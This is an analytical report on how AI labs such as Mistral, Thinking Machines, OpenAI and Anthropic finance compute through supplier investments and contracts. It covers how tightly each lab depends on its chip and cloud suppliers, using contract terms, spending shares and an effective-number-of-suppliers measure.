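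Mistral's loan is far smaller than the financing Anthropic has raised with suppliers' guarantees. The $63bn arranged for Anthropic's chips in October was about 76 times as large. Mistral's Paris site has 2.3% of the power capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and less than 1% of the 5 to 6 gigawatts that some forecasters expected OpenAI to have at the end of 2026.

Mistral is aiming for 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027, according to European Business Magazine. That would be about 1.7% of 12 gigawatts. Renting compute elsewhere would narrow the gap, but Mistral would have to rent several gigawatts to come close to the leaders.

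### What suppliers look for

Nvidia's choices suggest that a strong reputation can substitute for revenue. Murati and Sutskever had helped to lead OpenAI, so investors could judge them by their earlier work. But reputation is poor security, because a lender can seize chips if a lab fails but can't stop researchers from leaving, as many have at Thinking Machines.

A supplier also wants a large future order. An order from Thinking Machines for a gigawatt of computing capacity could bring Nvidia several times the roughly $3bn it may invest, though such an order matters less while other customers are waiting for the same chips.

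Another reason for Nvidia to back new labs is probably that they don't design their own chips. Google's own chips, TPUs, provide almost 4m of its 5m H100-equivalents. Amazon designs chips too, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million of them. As Nvidia's largest customers turn to alternatives, it benefits from new customers that build their software around its hardware. Thinking Machines agreed to design its training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips.

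Suppliers want different customers. Broadcom and Google gain when a lab uses TPUs, so a lab that Nvidia considers too friendly to rival chips may appeal to them. Competition between suppliers gives labs more than one chance at a deal, but it mostly helps labs that several suppliers already want. Anthropic, for example, has received investment from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Broadcom.

It is hard to measure how many good labs suppliers turn away. Cen and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents and mapped ties between about 9,700 organisations. They note that public documents omit private deals and that their dataset covers the large model providers best, so refusals would rarely appear in it. An analyst can at least work out which kinds of developer have little to offer suppliers.

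#### Universities and other non-profit groups

A university can't sell shares in itself, and its research groups rarely need enough compute to interest a supplier as future customers. It can ask for a donation or a discount, or apply for a government grant. Researchers can also study and modify capable models that others have released, such as Inkling, but this gives them no say in how companies train the next ones and no way to repeat the training at full scale.

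#### Developers of open models

A developer that releases its model's weights lets customers run the model on anyone's hardware, so it is harder for that developer than for OpenAI or Anthropic to promise a cloud company a large, steady order for inference. Open weights are less of a problem for a chip supplier, because whoever runs the model still needs chips. Nvidia's agreement with Thinking Machines even includes an effort to broaden access to open models.

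Open-model developers with well-known founders can attract supplier money. Small teams seem most likely to miss out if they have good results but no famous names and no plausible plan to rent hundreds of megawatts of data center capacity.

#### Chinese labs

An American supplier's willingness to accept shares may not help Chinese labs, because the supplier also needs permission to provide the compute. The US already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese labs could rent Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

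The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The effect will depend on how many licences the US grants and how well it enforces the rule. A Chinese lab could still offer shares to a domestic supplier such as Huawei, but would then be limited to the chips that Chinese companies can make or obtain.

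Chinese labs also have less revenue to spend. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Some can draw on other businesses, such as advertising and cloud services. How much compute they have is less clear, because Epoch AI has so far estimated labs' compute only for American developers. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) attributes this to Epoch AI's greater familiarity with the US industry.

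### Has entry become easier or harder?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that suppliers' investments let more companies reach the frontier. Both own very little compute, yet Epoch AI's median estimates place them first and third among the five labs. Without suppliers' investments, the companies with the most compute might all have been large technology groups. OpenAI and Anthropic had other investors too, so their position isn't due to suppliers alone.

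They also started when reaching the frontier cost much less. The table shows what it would cost to build a third of OpenAI's capacity at $38bn a gigawatt. The 2026 figure uses the middle of the outside forecasts, and the 2027 figure assumes 12 gigawatts.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | One-third of it | Up-front cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 0.63 GW | $24bn |
| 2026 | 5.5 GW | 1.8 GW | $70bn |
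| 2027 | 12 GW | 4 GW | $152bn |

A newcomer that raised $6bn could have paid for a quarter of this in 2025 but could pay for only 4% in 2027. The newcomer could rent instead, if someone else trusted it enough to build the capacity.

Paying in shares doesn't remove this obstacle, because a small company must give up a much larger stake than a large one to buy a gigawatt of compute. The table shows how much of each lab a supplier would own after accepting $38bn of new shares.

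| Lab's value before the deal | Share that the supplier would own |
|---|---|
| $12bn (Thinking Machines, as reported in April 2026) | 76% |
| $40bn (Thinking Machines in the proposed round) | 49% |
| $1.5tn (Anthropic at its public offering) | 2.5% |

Thinking Machines would have to hand over about half the company to buy its planned gigawatt entirely with shares.

The leading labs can increasingly pay for compute from sales. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30bn at the start of 2026 to $105bn by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. A new lab with no product has to persuade investors to match the money the leaders get from customers.

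Supplier money gives some labs without much revenue access to large clusters, but the known plans would leave them with less than a tenth of the leaders' capacity. The claim that entry has narrowed is better supported if "entry" means training at the same scale as OpenAI or Anthropic than if it only means building models of similar quality.

Labs behind the frontier can copy published methods and learn from existing models, so they can get close with much less compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, slightly more than in its previous measurement. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the leading open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Mistral or Thinking Machines could therefore stay within a year of the frontier with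 a small fraction of the leaders' compute, but overtaking the leaders would probably take much more.

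## How to judge a lab's dependence on its compute suppliers

A lab that reaches the frontier with a supplier's help may find it hard to leave that supplier. OpenAI became Microsoft's customer in 2019 and did not gain the right to choose its compute suppliers freely until 2025. An analyst can judge how tightly a deal ties a lab to its supplier by checking six things.

| What to check | How to measure it | Warning sign |
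|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier | Its share of the lab's compute spending, both now and in future commitments | More than half of either |
| Moving to other chips | Months and dollars needed to run the lab's models equally well elsewhere | More months than the supplier has to give as notice |
| Exclusivity | Share of the lab's work that it may run elsewhere, and any duty to offer the supplier new business first | The lab needs permission to add capacity |
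| Notice | Months needed to replace the capacity, minus months of notice | A gap of more than a few months |
| Votes and information | Votes, board seats, vetoes, and what the supplier can see of the lab's plans | A veto over fundraising or a sale |
| Competition | Whether the supplier trains rival models, and whose work comes first in a shortage | A rival that can cut the lab's supply |

Labs don't seem to publish what it costs to move their models to other chips, so an analyst has to estimate it. Suppose 100 engineers, each costing $1m a year, need six months to adapt a lab's software. That costs $50m. If the lab's compute bill matches Anthropic's third-quarter bill of $3.3bn a month, and a tenth of that compute sits idle during the six months, the lab also wastes about $2bn, far more than it spends on the engineers.

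A lab can do some of this work in advance. Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which jobs to run on which chips across its cloud providers. The company told investors that this took "years of significant investment to build", as Forlini reports, so a lab that waits until its supplier gives notice will start too late.

To judge whether a notice period is long enough, an analyst also needs to know how long it takes to find new capacity. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. If a supplier left on 90 days' notice, a lab with nothing else on order could be short of that capacity for 9 to 15 months.

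### Why a contract can matter more than a stake

Suppose a supplier owns 10% of Anthropic in non-voting shares. Even if the shares carried votes, the supplier would have only about 5% of the votes on most matters, because the founders' company holds 50.1%. The supplier could threaten to sell its shares, but selling would lower the value of its holding.

A supplier can have power over a lab without owning any shares. Suppose it provides $1bn of compute a month and can leave on 90 days' notice. If the lab needs a year to replace it, the lab goes without $9bn of compute. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, the lab could lose about $15bn of revenue, assuming it cuts the compute it uses for research and for serving customers in proportion.

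Shares give a supplier more power when they come with a board seat or a veto. They can also help the lab, since a supplier with a large stake loses money if it deprives the lab of chips.

Suppliers can also learn a lot about a lab without any formal right to information. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, and that this "could inform their competitive strategies". A cloud company sees how many chips a lab orders and when it wants them, which could reveal roughly when a large training run will start. An analyst should look for contract terms that keep this information from the supplier's own AI researchers.

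The parts of a prospectus that list large shareholders may omit compute suppliers that own shares in the lab. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic defines its principal holders and related persons by voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so those sections omit them, even though they are among Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Much of the money presumably came back to Microsoft as payment for computing. In January 2023 Microsoft committed much more, reportedly $10bn. In November 2023 Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of it, and that a significant part took the form of cloud computing instead of cash. Microsoft's commitments eventually reached $13bn, of which it had provided $11.6bn by September 2025.

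Microsoft got a share of OpenAI's future profits and a licence to use its technology, but no vote on its board. It still had influence over OpenAI. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept, and Altman was back within five days. The offer was credible because Microsoft already had the chips and a licence to the models. The employees' loyalty to Altman also contributed to his return.

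Exclusivity became a problem as OpenAI's demand for compute outgrew what Microsoft wanted to build. The companies loosened it in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Buy cloud computing only from Microsoft |
| June 2024 | Use Oracle's data centres as an extension of Microsoft's cloud |
| January 2025 | Buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to provide it |
| October 2025 | Buy compute from anyone |
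| April 2026 | Sell all its products through any cloud |

The January 2025 arrangement gave Microsoft a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order for compute before going elsewhere. Such a right can slow a lab down even if the supplier holding it always declines, because other suppliers may not want to spend time preparing an offer that the holder could match.

#### What OpenAI gave up in 2025

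OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It also faced a deadline, because SoftBank could have cut its planned investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Microsoft's power in these talks came from its existing contracts.

Under the agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth roughly $135bn. OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and continued to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue. For the time being, other companies could use OpenAI's models through its API only on Microsoft's cloud.

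In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI could develop some products with other companies. OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept control of the board. In April 2026 the two companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and capped OpenAI's total revenue-share payments.

OpenAI gained the freedom to use other suppliers partly by promising to buy $250bn of compute from Microsoft. That was probably a good trade, because OpenAI expected to need far more compute than that. But if its growth stalled, the commitment could leave it with no money to pay other suppliers.

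OpenAI's mix of suppliers changed more slowly than its contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found that close to half of the $34bn of costs in an OpenAI income statement went to Microsoft, including about 81% of OpenAI's direct cost of sales. If the statement covers 2025, when OpenAI spent about $16bn on cloud compute, Microsoft was still by far its largest supplier. The payments may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, in which case they overstate what OpenAI spent on compute.

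Future orders looked more balanced. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's known cloud commitments included $250bn to Microsoft, a reported $300bn to Oracle, $38bn to Amazon and $22.4bn to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Microsoft's share was about 41% and Oracle's was 49%, so OpenAI had gained a second major supplier but still depended on two companies for 90% of the total.

### Anthropic's suppliers in 2026

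Anthropic has spread its orders more widely than OpenAI had. The table covers Anthropic's five largest named suppliers with a published total. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the last column, which compares each contract's yearly value with the supplier's total revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Main chips | Trains rival models? | Yearly contract value as a share of supplier's revenue |
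|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | $125.2bn | TPUs | No | 39% |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | TPUs | Yes | 4.1% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Nvidia | Yes | 63% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | Trainium | Yes | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | Nvidia | Yes | 2.1% |

A lab's commitments to its compute suppliers change quickly, so an analyst should note the date of each figure. On 21 October, Parekh put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $111bn, based on a draft of the prospectus. By 2 November it had reached $121.3bn.

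Anthropic looks much more dependent on a single supplier when judged by its current spending than by its commitments. No supplier has more than about 14% of its $895.4bn in compute commitments. But SpaceX earned $5.03bn in the third quarter of 2026 from a company it calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter was $9.86bn. If Bloomberg is right and SpaceX's revenue matches what Anthropic recorded as compute costs, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter.

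SpaceX's share of Anthropic's chips was probably smaller than its share of Anthropic's compute spending, because Anthropic pays more for short-term capacity. Even so, SpaceX, which trains a competing model, may have been Anthropic's largest supplier that quarter. An analyst should therefore measure the largest supplier's share of both spending and chips.

#### The SpaceX contracts

In June 2026 SpaceX cited the 90-day exit in its two agreements with Anthropic as its reason for not filing the contracts with US regulators, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's filing later revealed longer terms, under which neither company can give notice on the first agreement until January 2027 or on the second until March. Anthropic could therefore lose the capacity from the first agreement in early April at the earliest, and from the second at the end of May.

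At full delivery, the two agreements cost about $3.1bn a month. If SpaceX ended both as soon as it could and Anthropic needed 12 months from the date of notice to replace the capacity, Anthropic would lose about $28bn worth of compute. This is a worst case because Anthropic has other capacity arriving in 2027, including the TPUs it ordered in April 2026, though it had planned to use much of that capacity for growth.

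SpaceX also has its own use for the chips. According to the filing that Willison quotes, Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. If SpaceX decided that Grok needed more compute, it would not have to find another customer for that capacity.

Anthropic may want to end its deal with SpaceX before SpaceX does. It told investors it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops. SpaceX would then lose a customer that provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

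When either side can end a contract by giving notice, the side that could more easily replace the other has more leverage. SpaceX has that advantage while chips are scarce, but in a slump Anthropic would have it and could leave or demand a lower price.

#### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic's plan for relying less on its competitors, Anthropic Direct, is to lease chips itself and put them in data centres that other companies build and operate for it. The first of these data centres opened in 2026. Anthropic commits to the building and its power supply early and chooses the chips later, when it knows more about what it needs.

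This order of events should improve Anthropic's bargaining position. 22V Research (2026), an investment-research firm, estimates that a building with power but no chips costs about $2m per megawatt a year, while recent contracts with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, cost about $16m with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips included. Anthropic could therefore hold a gigawatt of powered buildings for about $2bn a year, an eighth of the cost of renting the same capacity with chips, while chip companies competed to supply them.

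The drawback is that Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud company would otherwise carry. Its chip leases with Broadcom last five years, but some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20 and include take-or-pay terms. Some also pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap. When the chip leases end, Anthropic will have to fill those sites with three more generations of chips or find another buyer for the power.

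Anthropic Direct doesn't end Anthropic's dependence on its old suppliers. Its $125.2bn of lease payments to Broadcom go towards TPUs. If Anthropic moved from Google's cloud to its own TPU sites, Google would no longer control the buildings, but Anthropic would still need Google's chip designs and the software that runs on the chips.

### How much suppliers depend on labs

Losing Anthropic would badly hurt some of its suppliers. The yearly value of its contract with Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. For Akamai, a much longer-established business, the contract's yearly value is 39% of revenue, the same share as for Broadcom. Broadcom could also have to pay lenders up to about $72.5bn if Anthropic stopped paying its rent.

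Amazon, Google and Microsoft would each lose no more than about 4% of their revenue if Anthropic stopped being a customer, but Amazon and Google have much more at stake as investors. Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7bn on 30 September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Changes in that value can dominate Amazon's results. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon recorded $16.8bn of pre-tax gains on Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*).

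Microsoft depends more on OpenAI. It reported that OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or about $280bn, of its $625bn of contracted future cloud and software revenue at the end of 2025. Microsoft is building data centres partly because it expects this revenue.

#### Would they let a lab fail?

These figures show that suppliers have a reason to rescue a lab, but the supplier with the strongest reason may not have the money. Nscale could not save Anthropic. Amazon could provide tens of billions of dollars, but much of what it stands to lose is a paper gain. It paid $18bn for an investment it now values at $238.7bn, and it could still pay its bills if it lost the whole investment.

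If a lab with several suppliers runs short of cash, each supplier may wait for another to rescue it. Suppose the lab's failure would cost five suppliers $10bn each, and a rescue would cost $20bn. The rescue would save the suppliers $50bn in total, but none of them would spend $20bn alone to save $10bn, and they might not agree on how to share the cost before the lab ran out of cash. A single supplier facing the whole $50bn loss would pay for the rescue. Spreading orders therefore makes a lab less exposed to any one supplier, but it may also leave the lab without a supplier that has enough at stake to rescue it alone.

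A rescue might keep the lab's models running but end its independence. The rescuer could ask for exclusivity, a veto or a right to buy the company. Anthropic's founders and its trust could refuse, but they would have little bargaining power if the alternative was bankruptcy. Regulators might also object to a takeover by a competitor. Some already worry about deals that tie an investment to spending on the investor's cloud.

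#### What this does to bargaining power

A lab can benefit from its suppliers' dependence on it well before a crisis. Suppose demand for AI fell and Anthropic asked for a 20% cut, about $5bn a year, in the rent on its $125.2bn lease. Broadcom would have few other customers for the chips and would be facing calls on its guarantees, so it would have good reason to help arrange the cut, perhaps by covering part of the lenders' lost rent.

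While chips are scarce, a lab's threat to buy elsewhere would not work, because suppliers could find other customers. The lab's best chance to bargain during a shortage is before it signs, when it can compare offers from several suppliers. Once it has signed a take-or-pay commitment, it has to pay for that order, though it can still place its next one elsewhere.

### Does spreading purchases reduce dependence?

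The number of suppliers a lab uses doesn't show what those suppliers have in common, but investors tend to treat a higher number as a good sign. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), a financial-data company, warned that it would lower one of Anthropic's scores unless the filing set out a credible plan to use several suppliers after 2029.

A better measure is the effective number of suppliers:

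N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one supplier's share of the lab's orders. Five suppliers with equal shares give N = 5, while one supplier with 90% and four with 2.5% each give N = 1.2.

For the five suppliers in the table of Anthropic's commitments, N is about 4.6. The same orders look more concentrated when grouped by chip. If all of the Google and Broadcom orders are for TPUs and the others use the main chips listed, TPUs account for 47%, Nvidia's chips for 32% and Trainium for 21%, and N falls to 2.7. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of these chips, so N is close to 1 when the orders are grouped by manufacturer.

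Adding smaller suppliers barely reduces a lab's dependence. Parekh reports commitments of up to $86bn to Nscale and Lambda. If the two companies split this equally, N rises from 4.6 to 5.9 when counted by supplier. But both would be renting out Nvidia's chips, so N stays at 2.7 when counted by chip type.

Anthropic's orders may also become more concentrated. 22V Research estimates that chips made with Broadcom will provide more than 70% of Anthropic's compute by the end of the decade. That would put N at about 2 or less by chip type, no matter how many companies owned the data centers.

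Cen and colleagues describe the AI industry as a network in which a shortage at one company can spread to everyone that depends on it, directly or indirectly. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would hit all of Anthropic's suppliers at once. Spreading orders among them would not protect Anthropic from that, though it could keep using the chips it already had.

Newer suppliers can be less reliable too. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8bn of Anthropic's commitments, or 24%, can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or facilities. Almost all of this is due after September 2027. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9bn of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site.

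Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in October that lenders had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that rely on AI data centres for their revenue. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with these companies. But Lambda's trouble selling bonds that month suggests some of them are struggling to borrow. If they can't raise the money, Anthropic will have to buy more from the large suppliers it was trying to rely on less.

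Still, having several suppliers protects a lab against the decisions of any one of them. If Google gave its own models priority next year, Anthropic could move some of its work to Trainium or Nvidia chips, because it has already built the software for that. OpenAI did not have that option in 2023. The protection is greatest when the lab has spare capacity, and Anthropic had very little in late 2026, when it was still paying extra for chips at short notice.
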